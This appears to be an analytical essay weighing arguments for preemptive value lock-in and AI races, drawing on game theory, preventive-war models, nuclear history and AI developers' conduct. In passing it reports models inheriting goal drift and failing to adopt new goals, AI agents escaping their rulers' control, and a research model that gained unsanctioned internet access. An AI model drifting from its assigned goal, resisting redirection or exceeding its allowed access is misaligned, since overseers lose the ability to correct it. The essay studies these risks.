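Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations, or to keep the world stable for centuries of moral reflection, could itself freeze values. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than under open competition, and complains that MacAskill does not consider the risk. The objection is strong against a rule that no country may become dominant, since the enforcer may have to be more powerful than any country. It is weaker against a ban on claiming asteroids, at least while few countries can reach them and launches are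 easy to see.

A permanent ban on lock-in is itself a form of preemptive lock-in, although it leaves far more open than an entrenched creed or ruling party would. Somebody fixes a rule now, for fear of what others would fix later, and denies later people the choice of removing it. A permanent ban is also an exception to its own rule. Jefferson wanted France to declare in its constitution that no debt could last beyond 19 years, and by his own principle that declaration would also have expired after 19 years.

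Making the ban renewable removes the inconsistency but also much of the protection. If the ban came up for a vote once a generation, every 20 years, and had a 95 per cent chance of renewal each time, it would have about an 8 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years without a break. To have a 95 per cent chance of lasting that long, it would need about a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each vote, and a rule that secure is close to locked in. The ban therefore differs from preemptive lock-in in degree, though the difference can be very large.

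### Three tests for a ban on lock-in

The size of the difference depends on whether later people can amend the rule, whether it binds its authors as tightly as everyone else, and whether it leaves its authors with extra power. A right to amend does little if the authors can veto every change. A rule that applies equally to everyone can still have unequal effects. For example, a freeze on new chip factories restricts every country in the same way but preserves the advantage of the country with the most factories. Authors who appoint themselves to enforce a fair rule also gain power that the rule itself does not mention.

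| Rule | Can later people amend it? | Does it bind its authors equally? | Does it give its authors extra power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferson's 19-year limit | Yes, since every law lapses | Yes | No |
| Intelsat's interim terms | Yes, but the old terms last until members agree on new ones | No, the United States had a guaranteed majority | Yes, for over eight years |
| A treaty delaying claims in space | Yes, if it includes a review date | Yes, though it costs the leading space powers most | Little, if many countries monitor it |
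| One AGI project with a monopoly | Only if the project allows it | No, only members may build AGI | Yes, a great deal |

The proposal in the last row comes from people who want to avoid lock-in. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* warns that the first project to build AGI could unintentionally become a world government, and recommends an explicitly interim, time-bound arrangement run by a coalition of democracies. Forethought would offer excluded countries major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* says the project should avoid locking in major decisions where possible, but should also have a monopoly on AGI development and stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

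Intelsat's members could leave with three months' notice, and the Soviet Union was free to launch a competing system. An AGI monopoly could not allow former members or outsiders to build AGI. The countries left out would have to trust the coalition to give up its monopoly when the term ended, and they would have no AGI of their own to bargain with.

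## Whether lasting lock-in is coming anyway

A pivotal act, an early treaty and an AGI monopoly all ask other people to accept serious risks. Supporters often justify these risks by saying that lock-in is coming anyway, which can mean at least four things:

1. Lasting lock-in is technically feasible.
2. Some lasting lock-in is likely at some point.
3. It is likely soon.
4. A particular rival will lock in something bad unless we act first.

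The prospect of lock-in is a reason to act first only if others would otherwise entrench something worse. Lock-in could be feasible, likely and close, and still come about through a decent agreement that a first mover would only disrupt. Yet the most detailed work on the subject is about feasibility.

### Storing values without loss

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, but not superintelligence. They argue that people could use such AI to preserve a detailed set of values without losing any information, and to build an institution that faithfully pursued those values. They also argue that this institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers backed it.

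Writing preserves values badly. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology, and they did not record enough for us to work it out. Instead of relying on a written text alone, an institution meant to preserve democracy could store a mind that answers questions, either an emulation of a founder's brain or an AI that had discussed many difficult cases with the founders.

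Stored bits occasionally flip from 0 to 1 or back, but copying can correct this. Replying to a reader, Finnveden calculated how to keep a petabyte of data (8 × 10^15 bits) safe for a billion years if each bit has a 1.5 × 10^-11 chance of flipping on any day. In a single copy, each bit would flip five or six times on average, leaving only noise. Suppose the institution keeps five copies, compares them daily and resets every bit to the majority value. An error then survives only if at least three copies of the same bit flip on the same day, which has a probability of about

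10 × (1.5 × 10^-11)^3 ≈ 3 × 10^-32

per bit per day, where 10 is the number of ways to choose three copies from five. Multiplying by the number of bits and the number of days gives about 1 in 10,000, so the whole petabyte has about a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving. With only three copies, about two million errors would get through.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a working civilization keeps replacing the hardware. A fire could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would spread them around the world.

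### Going back to an earlier copy

Error correction protects a mind from damage, but not from changing its views as it learns. An AI that runs anything has to learn new facts, and learning might change its values if they are spread across many habits and intuitions, as people's seem to be. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restoring the original mind whenever an important question comes up. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

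Suppose that a thousand years from now, the institution has to decide whether a new kind of digital being may vote. It starts several fresh copies of its original judge, explains the situation to each in a different order and lets them discuss it. AI systems that have been working for centuries must justify their advice to copies that haven't shared their experiences. If the fresh copies strongly object, the institution looks for the cause and resets or redesigns the older systems.

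If each of five judges has an independent 10 per cent chance of getting a case wrong, the majority will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. But copies of the same mind may make the same mistakes. If one case in a hundred contains an argument that misleads every copy, adding copies can't bring the error rate below 1 per cent. Varying the order of the explanations helps only if the order affects the copies' decisions.

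Current AI systems keep to their goals in some conditions and drift in others. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximize profits in a simulated stock market while messages pressed them to reduce emissions instead. All the newer models they tested kept to the goal for 30 rounds, apart from minor fluctuations. But when models took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model that had drifted, several continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the trading experiments. When the instructions in another test changed halfway through from maximizing profits to minimizing emissions, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal.

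These experiments used short simulations and models from 2024 and 2025, so they provide little evidence about what a determined institution could build after AGI. They do support resetting, since the drift came from the record of earlier actions, which a fresh copy would not have. But a judge has to read an account of a case before deciding it, and whoever writes the account could pass on their own drift.

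A very cautious institution could keep its systems away from troubling arguments, halt philosophical inquiry or even stop technological progress. That might work for a world government, but a country with competitors would risk falling behind. The surest protection against drift is therefore available mainly to an institution that has already overcome its rivals.

### Holding off everyone else

The argument that lock-in could last millions of years also relies on dominance. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution with uncontested economic and military power and as many loyal AI systems as it wants. To stay dominant, it might only have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating an equally strong competitor or escaping into space. If necessary, it could assign one AI to watch each person. The paper estimates that renting chips with roughly the computing power of a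 human brain cost $10 an hour in 2022, or about $88,000 a year for each person watched. If computing prices fell tenfold each decade, the cost would drop below $900 a year after 20 years.

Dictators have usually lost power to invaders, rebels or disloyal supporters, or have died and left it to people with other ideas. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. An institution that ruled the world through machines that obeyed it would face none of these threats, so past instability is weak evidence that lock-in will remain impossible, though it is better evidence that dominance is hard to achieve.

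The authors are confident that values could be stored and that a dominant institution could defend itself, and somewhat less confident that AI could be aligned and drift prevented. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a stable society lasting trillions of years is possible, but they would defend only "at least 20 per cent" as a fairly robust estimate.

They do not claim that anyone will build such an institution. Perhaps almost nobody would want one whose goals they couldn't later change, and most people might reach similar moral views after enough thought. Nor do they claim that it would be good. Locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, though they see some appeal in permanent human rights, or in an institution that only voting or moral reflection could change. They also warn that constantly resetting AI systems might seriously wrong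 those systems if the systems are conscious.

### Reasons to expect lock-in, and reasons for doubt

MacAskill goes beyond feasibility in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, his August 2025 essay for Forethought. He thinks history has been turbulent partly because people die, cannot choose their successors' values and cannot control outsiders or unexpected events. He describes four ways to gain more control over the future:

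- People could set up AGI institutions of the kind just described.
- They could live indefinitely. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the army and Politburo with copies of himself.
- They could design later generations to share their values. A dictator whose subjects were loyal by design would not need to watch them.
- They could change their own minds irreversibly, for instance so that no evidence could ever shake their faith.

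Three other developments would make disruption less likely. Inventors might run out of important things to invent, power might become concentrated in a few hands, or defense might become so much easier than attack that borders stopped changing. Such an advantage for defense could produce lock-in without a world ruler, because if nobody can conquer a defended star system, whoever settles it first may keep it indefinitely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) adds that advanced AI could let countries make irrevocable commitments.

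Some of these mechanisms would not do much alone. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished at the time, which found that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged. But it also cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China.

To reach MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity, a government uses each period in power to secure a longer one. But longer periods alone are not enough. Suppose a government secures 10 years in power, then 20, then 40, doubling each time, with a 20 per cent chance of losing power in each period. Its chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years, is about 11 per cent, and it will almost certainly fall eventually. If the 20 per cent risk instead halves with each new period, its chance of lasting indefinitely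 is about 65 per cent. Escape velocity therefore requires a government's security to grow faster than new threats accumulate.

Hanson doubts that immortality leads to stable values or world domination. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. Software is immortal too, but it changes and "rots". He also finds it easy to imagine a world of competing immortals. He thinks the takeover MacAskill fears is remotely plausible only in a "foom" scenario, in which one AI very quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity.

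The comparison with firms is fairly weak, because a firm cannot restore its founders' minds or reset its staff. The software comparison is better, because a program can stay exactly the same and still stop working as the systems around it change, and a perfectly preserved constitution might fail similarly. Hanson had argued against foom many times before he wrote this review in 2022, but AI has improved so quickly since then that fast scenarios are harder to dismiss. Fast progress across several competing developers still wouldn't mean that one of them had left the rest behind.

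Schliesser complains that MacAskill treats technology as the cause of lock-in and neglects the institutions that keep values diverse. Writing helped ideas last for thousands of years, but it also led to a great many new ones. MacAskill compares the present to China's Hundred Schools of Thought, when many philosophies competed before the culture became fixed. Schliesser replies that the same era is known as the Warring States period, and that the absence of an empire helped its schools flourish. He thinks the division of labor or free speech may also sustain diversity, so war isn't required.

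His other objection is that the great powers are unlikely to agree on a permanent institution, but lock-in doesn't require their agreement. One country might become dominant. Countries could also lock in their own constitutions separately, and having several locked-in constitutions would make the world no freer than having one.

Goldstein and Salib develop the institutional objection in their August 2026 paper. They think the main question is how a "dominant institution" of the kind the feasibility argument requires could arise, since no government or company has ever been one. Elections, separated powers and individual rights exist partly to prevent this, and they see no obvious path to dominance if AGI emerges in liberal democracies. They also don't see why groups that can already bind themselves with contracts and laws would want a much stronger AI-enforced bargain. A ruler's AI agents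 might also have their own goals and come into conflict with him.

This makes lock-in by a democracy look less likely, but checks within a country do little to stop another country from becoming dominant. The point about disobedient AI agents is less comforting, since AI systems that escaped their ruler's control might lock in something worse. Goldstein and Salib also argue that permanently fixed values need not ruin the future, because markets can serve people's preferences even when participants are selfish. They concede that this argument is less reassuring if welfare is something other than satisfied preferences.

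Lock-in might even happen without anyone intending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) suggests that AI models learn people's beliefs, reinforce them in conversation and then learn from the results, and that this loop may lead a population to settle on false beliefs. It reports sudden, sustained drops in diversity after releases of new GPT models. The timing fits the loop, but other things may have changed with each release. The paper's definition of lock-in also requires only that some ideas become dominant and persistent. If the loop is real, seizing power before a rival would not break it.

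### What MacAskill's estimate implies

MacAskill thinks lasting effects are fairly likely within our lifetimes. He cites a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus of a 77 per cent chance of AGI by 2045, and expects AI progress to give powerful people both the means and a motive to secure their position. He also points to the long history of attempts to suppress rival beliefs. A crusade helped to wipe out Catharism in Europe, but in England Elizabeth I reversed Mary I's religious policy within a few years. These cases are better evidence that rulers will try to entrench themselves than that they will succeed.

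In the Forethought essay, he estimates that, overall, "the expected variance in the value of the future" will fall by about a third this century. Variance here measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread for someone looking ahead from a given date. He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI.

This figure could reflect either a one-in-three chance that everything is settled by 2100, with nothing settled otherwise, or the certainty that this century settles a few important matters that account for a third of the variance, such as who owns the nearby stars. A good settlement reduces variance as much as a bad one, so the figure does not imply a one-in-three chance of permanent dictatorship.

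In the version with a one-in-three chance that everything is settled, if 60 per cent of that chance comes from human choices, the chance of a settlement chosen by people is 20 per cent. If half of those settlements would be bad, and treaties or domestic checks would prevent a quarter of the bad ones, the remaining risk is 7.5 per cent over the century. In the earlier example, acting first required a risk above 52 per cent. The lower figure would justify acting first only for someone who was almost certain to succeed and whose terms were nearly as good as an open future. A first mover who also feared misaligned AI would have to add part of the other 13 per cent, but the total would still be well below 52.

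MacAskill uses his estimate to argue that efforts to improve the long-term future can have lasting effects, and it supports that argument much better than it supports preemptive lock-in. People who accept the estimate have good reason to work on laws, treaties and safeguards now, but they also have a reason to be patient, since it implies that about two thirds of the variance will remain in 2100.

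### Evidence about a particular rival

To justify acting first, our developer needs evidence about the specific rivals its plan would stop. If the plan would stop every rival, the developer can add up the risks they pose. Several observations should change its estimate of how likely a bad lock-in is.

| What to watch | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's lead | It grows quickly as AI takes over the rival's research | Competitors keep catching up within months |
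| Control of military and police AI | One leader commands it and nobody can refuse | Several independent bodies can inspect it and block orders |
| Stability of AI goals | The rival's systems keep their goals through long tasks and handovers | New systems keep inheriting drift from old ones |
| Aims abroad | The rival prepares to impose its rules on other countries | It accepts limits that outsiders can verify |
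| Leaving office | Leaders cancel elections or abolish term limits | Leaders with powerful AI lose elections and go |

Evidence about whether AI systems can keep their goals stable affects both sides of the comparison. If a rival's systems can't, its lock-in is less likely to last, but ours probably is too. Unstable goals also make a misaligned AI more likely. General signs that beliefs are becoming more alike should hardly change the estimated chance of lasting lock-in, because they don't show that any rival is close to winning.

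### How belief in lock-in can help to bring it about

Expecting a rival to attempt lock-in can make the rival more likely to attempt it. In the earlier example, two powers both preferred an open future, and each did better by holding back if it thought the other was more than 60 per cent likely to do the same. Suppose each puts that chance at 65 per cent, until a widely read forecast of inevitable lock-in lowers it to 55. Both now try to fix terms, and the forecast appears to have been right. A warning that led them to accept inspections could instead make lock-in less likely, so forecasters should say what might prevent lock-in as well as how likely it is.

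The preparations can also outlast the fear that prompted them. MacAskill expects governments in an intelligence explosion to want widespread surveillance, partly to protect themselves from new weapons and sudden upheaval. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that once a society has paid the fixed costs of enforcing agreements and checking its AI systems, making its institutions far more durable might add little expense. A government that built such a system only to hold off a rival for ten years would already have much of what it needed to stay in power indefinitely, and a successor with worse intentions could take over the system intact.

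## Whether acting first makes the race worse

Critch warned that planning a pivotal act makes rivals more desperate. Preparing to fix lasting terms could do the same, which would raise b, the chance that a rival entrenches something bad if we wait. In the earlier example, acting first was worth 48 and waiting was worth 100 × (1 − b). Suppose b is 0.4 before our developer starts preparing to fix terms for everyone, and rises to 0.6 afterward because the rival notices and prepares too. The value of waiting then falls from 60 to 40. If the directors review their plan at that point, they will conclude that they were right to prepare, even though waiting would still be better than acting first if they had never started.

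Once a first mover has begun, it can't estimate b just by watching its rivals, because some of their behavior is a response to its own.

### Two possible first movers

As an illustration, suppose two powers can each either hold back or try to fix lasting terms. The payoffs are the same for both, and these are ours:

| | The other holds back | The other acts |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 4 | 1 |
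| We act | 3 | 2 |

Let r again be our estimate of the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is worth 4r + (1 − r) and acting is worth 3r + 2(1 − r), so holding back is better only if r is above 50 per cent. Now suppose the payoff for acting while the other side holds back is 5 instead of 3, so that each side would rather dictate terms than share an open future. Acting is then worth 5r + 2(1 − r), which is 1 more than holding back whatever r is. Both sides act and get 2 each, although each would have got 4 if neither had acted.

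Game theorists call the first version a trust dilemma and the second a prisoner's dilemma. Inspections can solve the trust dilemma by raising r, but they can't solve the prisoner's dilemma by themselves.

Preemptive lock-in and ordinary racing overlap in practice. *counter considerations on ai arms races*, an online essay, describes advocates of an American race for decisive advantage as asking, in effect, how to make American values dominate the world's future. But the loser of a race to fix lasting terms can't catch up later, as the loser of a race to build something often can. In the first version of the game, suppose this permanence cuts the loser's payoff from 1 to −2. Holding back then requires r to be above 80 per cent instead of 50, so in this example it takes more trust to hold back when a rival might lock in its terms than when it might only get ahead.

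Mild terms can have the opposite effect. If the loser would still get 3 under the first mover's terms, each side would do better to hold back, whatever the other did. A ban on one-person rule that bound its makers equally might come close to this, provided the rival believed the first mover would stop there.

### Whether superpowers face a trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. For the sake of argument, they accept the assumptions of those who support racing, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments know this and want above all to survive. They point out that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

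A government that expected a rival's project to cancel out its own nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. The leader in the race could avoid this in only three cases. Its rivals might be unaware of the danger, but then there would be no reason to race. It might hide the project, but that is implausible for something that needs enormous data centers. Or its rivals might think they could win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Spying by rivals doesn't help the leader either, since those who can steal its work will keep up and those who can't may turn to force.

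Losing control of a system able to overwhelm every army would also be catastrophic. The system would probably have improved too fast for anyone to adapt the methods of controlling it. Whoever commanded it would have the same advantage over their own country's institutions as over foreign ones.

In Katzke and Futerman's example, each side gets 10 if both refrain and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the other side gets 0. Refraining is then better if the chance that the other side also refrains is above one in nine. They therefore think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. They add that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, though they concede that this would change if developers could spread training across many sites or use far less computing power.

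In another of their examples, a government could still choose to build. It estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it refrains. If it regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it builds. But if building also brings an independent 15 per cent chance of a ruinous war, the combined risk is 23.5 per cent and the government should refrain. Even without the risk of war, it should refrain if its inspectors could reduce the chance of China building a system to below 10 per cent.

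*The Manhattan Trap* assumes that governments mainly want to survive, which is the weak point in its argument. Supporters of acting first fear a ruler who wants to dominate, for whom the payoff of 3 in the first game is really 5. The paper's argument applies much less to such a ruler, although he too would die in a nuclear war or lose control of his machines.

### Enmity, the number of teams and information

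*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up to build the first AI. Each of n teams has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is skill minus safety, builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s, where s is the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e measures enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

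If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each weighs a slightly better chance of winning against a slightly greater chance of ruining its own victory. These balance when s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. The paper also gives formulas for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With µ set at 1, so that skill matters no more than corner-cutting, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

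| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity raises the risk of disaster in every row of the table. Preemptive lock-in can add to enmity, because a team that plans to fix terms for everyone gives the others a reason to dread its success. If two teams with no information about skill come to dread each other's success, and enmity (e) rises from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 50%. Adding teams also raises the risk in this table, but it can lower the risk when skill matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own skill.

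Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about skill, because a team that learns it is behind, or that a rival is close, has more reason to gamble. This could count against the inspections that reassurance depends on, but a later model weakens the finding. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), luck plays a part, so the team with the best score doesn't always win. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities compete less if they are far apart but cut safety drastically if they are close. Public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless small leads nearly always decide the race.

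Both models are crude. Neither allows for an agreement or lets a team change course as it learns, and neither shows how much enmity a plan to fix lasting terms would create. But they give a first mover reason to consider how its plans look to the team in second place, which would be choosing its own safety precautions at the same time.

### Preventive war

A rival that can't win the race might attack instead. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) explains why two governments might fight even when both know everything relevant and both would prefer a deal. Suppose one side is growing stronger. To avoid war, it could promise its neighbor generous terms for years to come, but it will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger. Its neighbor foresees this and fights while it still has a good chance of winning, to "lock in" a share that it would otherwise expect to lose.

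In Powell's version of this story, if both sides care enough about the future, war follows when

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the coming shift in the chance of winning a war and d is the fraction of everything at stake that fighting would destroy. A shift of 10 percentage points makes war worthwhile only if it would destroy less than about 9 per cent. A decisive strategic advantage is a much larger shift. If a rival is about to go from an even chance of victory to certainty, Δ is 0.5, and war is worthwhile if it would destroy less than a third.

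This logic applies to both sides of an AI race. Our developer, with a six-month lead that may not last, is in the position of the side about to decline, and it wants to lock in terms while it can. But if its lead is growing towards a decisive advantage, its rival is the side about to decline. The developer's promise to use its power only for a few protections is the sort that Powell thinks nobody will believe.

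The rising side might avoid a war by limiting its own future strength. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, notes that governments sometimes create demilitarized zones or abandon weapons programs for this reason. But the other side has to be able to see the limits. According to Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, the political scientists Debs and Monteiro argue that uncertainty can produce preventive war whether or not the feared country is arming. Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, over a nuclear program that did not exist. A developer with no plan to take over could therefore still provoke an attack if outsiders had no way to check.

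In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give reasons to doubt that anyone would go to war over AI soon. Officials are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a strike might not destroy the other side's program, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and the danger would increase if one side's AI were plainly going through an intelligence explosion. Rendall et al. object that Aschenbrenner's plan for an American lead assumes that China would not attack before the lead became decisive. The entente has the same problem, since Amodei wants its adversaries to see that they can't win.

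They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, since it neither talks nor behaves that way in public, but they warn that it may feel compelled to start if American officials keep insisting that it already has. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, had earlier warned that talk of a race, like a race itself, could encourage people to skimp on safety and governance or make conflict more likely. Some of the people who talk of a race have something to gain. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes an essay against safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen calls Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI".

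### If only the careful hold back

The obvious reply is that careful people who hold back leave the field to careless ones. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, which applies this argument to countries and says an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

The reply describes a real possibility. In the model that Roussel and colleagues build, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and each of two countries can race or pause. Both pause if both fear catastrophe enough, and both race if neither does. In the intermediate case, which they call "Subversion", the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and would probably win anyway, while the country behind races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, suggests when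 this is likely. A country that trails only a little and is highly hostile will cut corners to gamble for the lead, but one that is far behind or only moderately hostile will hold off unless it catches up.

Whether the careful developer should stay in the race depends on how much its presence hurries the others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a careful developer's AI would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one's 40 per cent, and that the careful developer has a 60 per cent chance of getting there first. The overall risk is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 22 per cent, and it rises to 40 per cent if the careful developer leaves. But if competition adds twenty percentage points to each developer's risk, the overall risk with both in the race is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 60 = 42 per cent, compared with 40 per cent if the careful developer leaves and the other no longer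 hurries. It is hard to know which case we are in, and a developer that has already decided to compete is a poor judge of it.

There is also a reasonable case for speed. The political scientist Sarah Kreps has argued that faster progress towards AGI could make relations between countries more stable. Her argument appears in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), which examines whether the race itself or the ambiguous period before AGI arrives is more dangerous. If the ambiguous period is more dangerous, shortening it might help.

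The reply is, at most, a reason for a careful developer to keep building. The developer can stay at the frontier, publish its safety work and lobby for regulation without preparing to bind everyone else permanently. To justify preemptive lock-in, a defender also has to show that keeping pace would not be enough.

### The atomic bomb and the missile gap

In August 1939 the physicist Leo Szilárd warned President Roosevelt, in a letter signed by Albert Einstein, that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Szilárd had thought of the nuclear chain reaction six years earlier and kept it secret because he feared what it could do. He and many of his colleagues worked on the American bomb because they feared a German monopoly more. Haydn Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?* recounts that Germany's leaders decided against a full program in June 1942. They expected a bomb to take three or four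 years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the labor and materials elsewhere. The United States went on to spend 0.4 per cent of its national income on its own bomb project in the peak year.

The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb, but almost all its scientists kept working after that reason disappeared. Joseph Rotblat, who learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up on building one, was the only scientist to resign on those grounds. Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb".

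A similar mistake followed in the late 1950s, when American analysts feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles and could destroy most American bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg, then at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the air force, was so sure of disaster that he didn't join its pension plan. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate found that the Soviet Union had four such missiles and the United States had about forty. Nikita Khrushchev had boasted of producing missiles "like sausages", presumably to deter the United States, but his bluff helped to spur the American buildup. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), citing the AI expert Missy Cummings, points out that AI may be even easier to bluff about.

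Belfield thinks the American effort may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade and long-range missiles by about five years. Both figures are guesses about what would have happened otherwise. He chose his cases because they were mistakes, so we can't use them to estimate how often people who fear a race are wrong, and he acknowledges errors in the other direction, such as an American forecast that a Soviet bomb would take ten years. The scientists acted reasonably on what they knew. A German bomb would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of one could justify the project in 1942. The justification was much weaker by the end of 1944, and by then somebody should have been responsible for asking whether there was still a rival.

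For four years after Hiroshima, the United States had the kind of lead that supporters of acting first would like to use. Its officials feared an arms race they could not win safely. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, their representative, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban first and controls afterwards. Each side would have been exposed to the other in the meantime, which is Powell's problem. Just over two weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States began testing bombs at Bikini Atoll. Belfield cites historians who blame the failure of international control partly on American lack of interest and partly on Stalin's distrust. A more generous offer might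 still have failed, since Stalin's own bomb program was already under way.

Between 1945 and 1948, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued repeatedly that the United States should use its monopoly on the atomic bomb to press the Soviet Union into accepting international control of atomic weapons, and threaten war if the Soviets refused. He hoped the threat would be enough. He feared that once both sides had the bomb, they would fight a war that ended civilization, and that no later chance to prevent it would be as good. His proposal was a nearly pure case of preemptive lock-in, with a world authority as the protection.

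The United States did not follow Russell's advice, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, with much help from spies inside the American project. Russell was right that the monopoly would end. The war he expected has not happened, but that doesn't prove the risk was small. President Kennedy later put the odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis at "between 1/3 and even". We also can't know whether Stalin would have given in to an ultimatum. The United States failed to negotiate lasting terms while it held an enormous technical lead, and the Soviet Union spent those years building a bomb.

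### Developers who feared each other

AI companies have used some of the same reasoning, though they have fewer means than a government. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and others founded OpenAI that December. In September 2017 OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman that one of the company's goals was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create one, and Sutskever replied that they should therefore not adopt a structure that would let Musk become a dictator himself. The emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

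The number of competing companies grew. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded xAI in 2023. Google rushed out a chatbot within months of OpenAI's ChatGPT and then merged its two main AI laboratories. In Armstrong's model, going from two fully hostile teams to three raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent when nobody knows any team's skill. But Google might have moved just as fast without OpenAI, and ChatGPT also alerted governments and the public to what was coming. The emails are good evidence of what the founders feared, but they don't show how the technology would have developed if the founders had stayed out.

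Anthropic's founding rationale is a careful version of the reply that holding back leaves the field to others. In the constitution for its Claude models, the company calls its position a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. It also promised at first to pause development if its safety measures failed to keep up. According to *The AI Race*, an online essay, Anthropic removed that commitment when it revised its policy in early 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, explained that it didn't make sense to make "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

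In the two-player game, a company does this when it prefers that everyone hold back but thinks r is too low. Competitors may sincerely say the same about Anthropic. The change shows that a promise to stop can become less appealing to the company that made it as the race intensifies, which is when others would most need to rely on it. It doesn't show that competitors sped up because of anything Anthropic did, or that Anthropic would have broken the old promise when the time came to stop.

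OpenAI did stop later that year, but because it was afraid of its own system. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the company says it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It didn't ask competitors to stop too. Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, but it had presumably been working on them since long before the pause, so their timing is weak evidence of how it responded.

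Eleven days is about 5 per cent of a seven-month lead. A leading developer can evidently give up that much of its lead when something has visibly gone wrong, but this is not enough to conclude that it would stop for six months because of an argument.

### Texas and California

Electoral maps are a more modest example, but both sides acted in public and one put its conditions in writing. American states normally redraw their congressional districts once a decade, after the census. In the summer of 2025, Texas Republicans redrew theirs mid-decade at President Trump's urging. Their party held the House of Representatives by a few seats and feared losing it in the 2026 midterms, so they designed the new map to win up to five more seats.

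California's Democrats feared that Texas would decide control of the House by redrawing its map before anyone voted. They proposed replacing the map drawn by their state's independent commission with one designed to win them about five more seats. At first, the new map would take effect only if Texas or another state redrew its own. Texas did, and the legislators dropped the condition. In November 2025 about 64 per cent of California's voters approved the change as Proposition 50, which returns map-drawing to the commission after the 2030 census.

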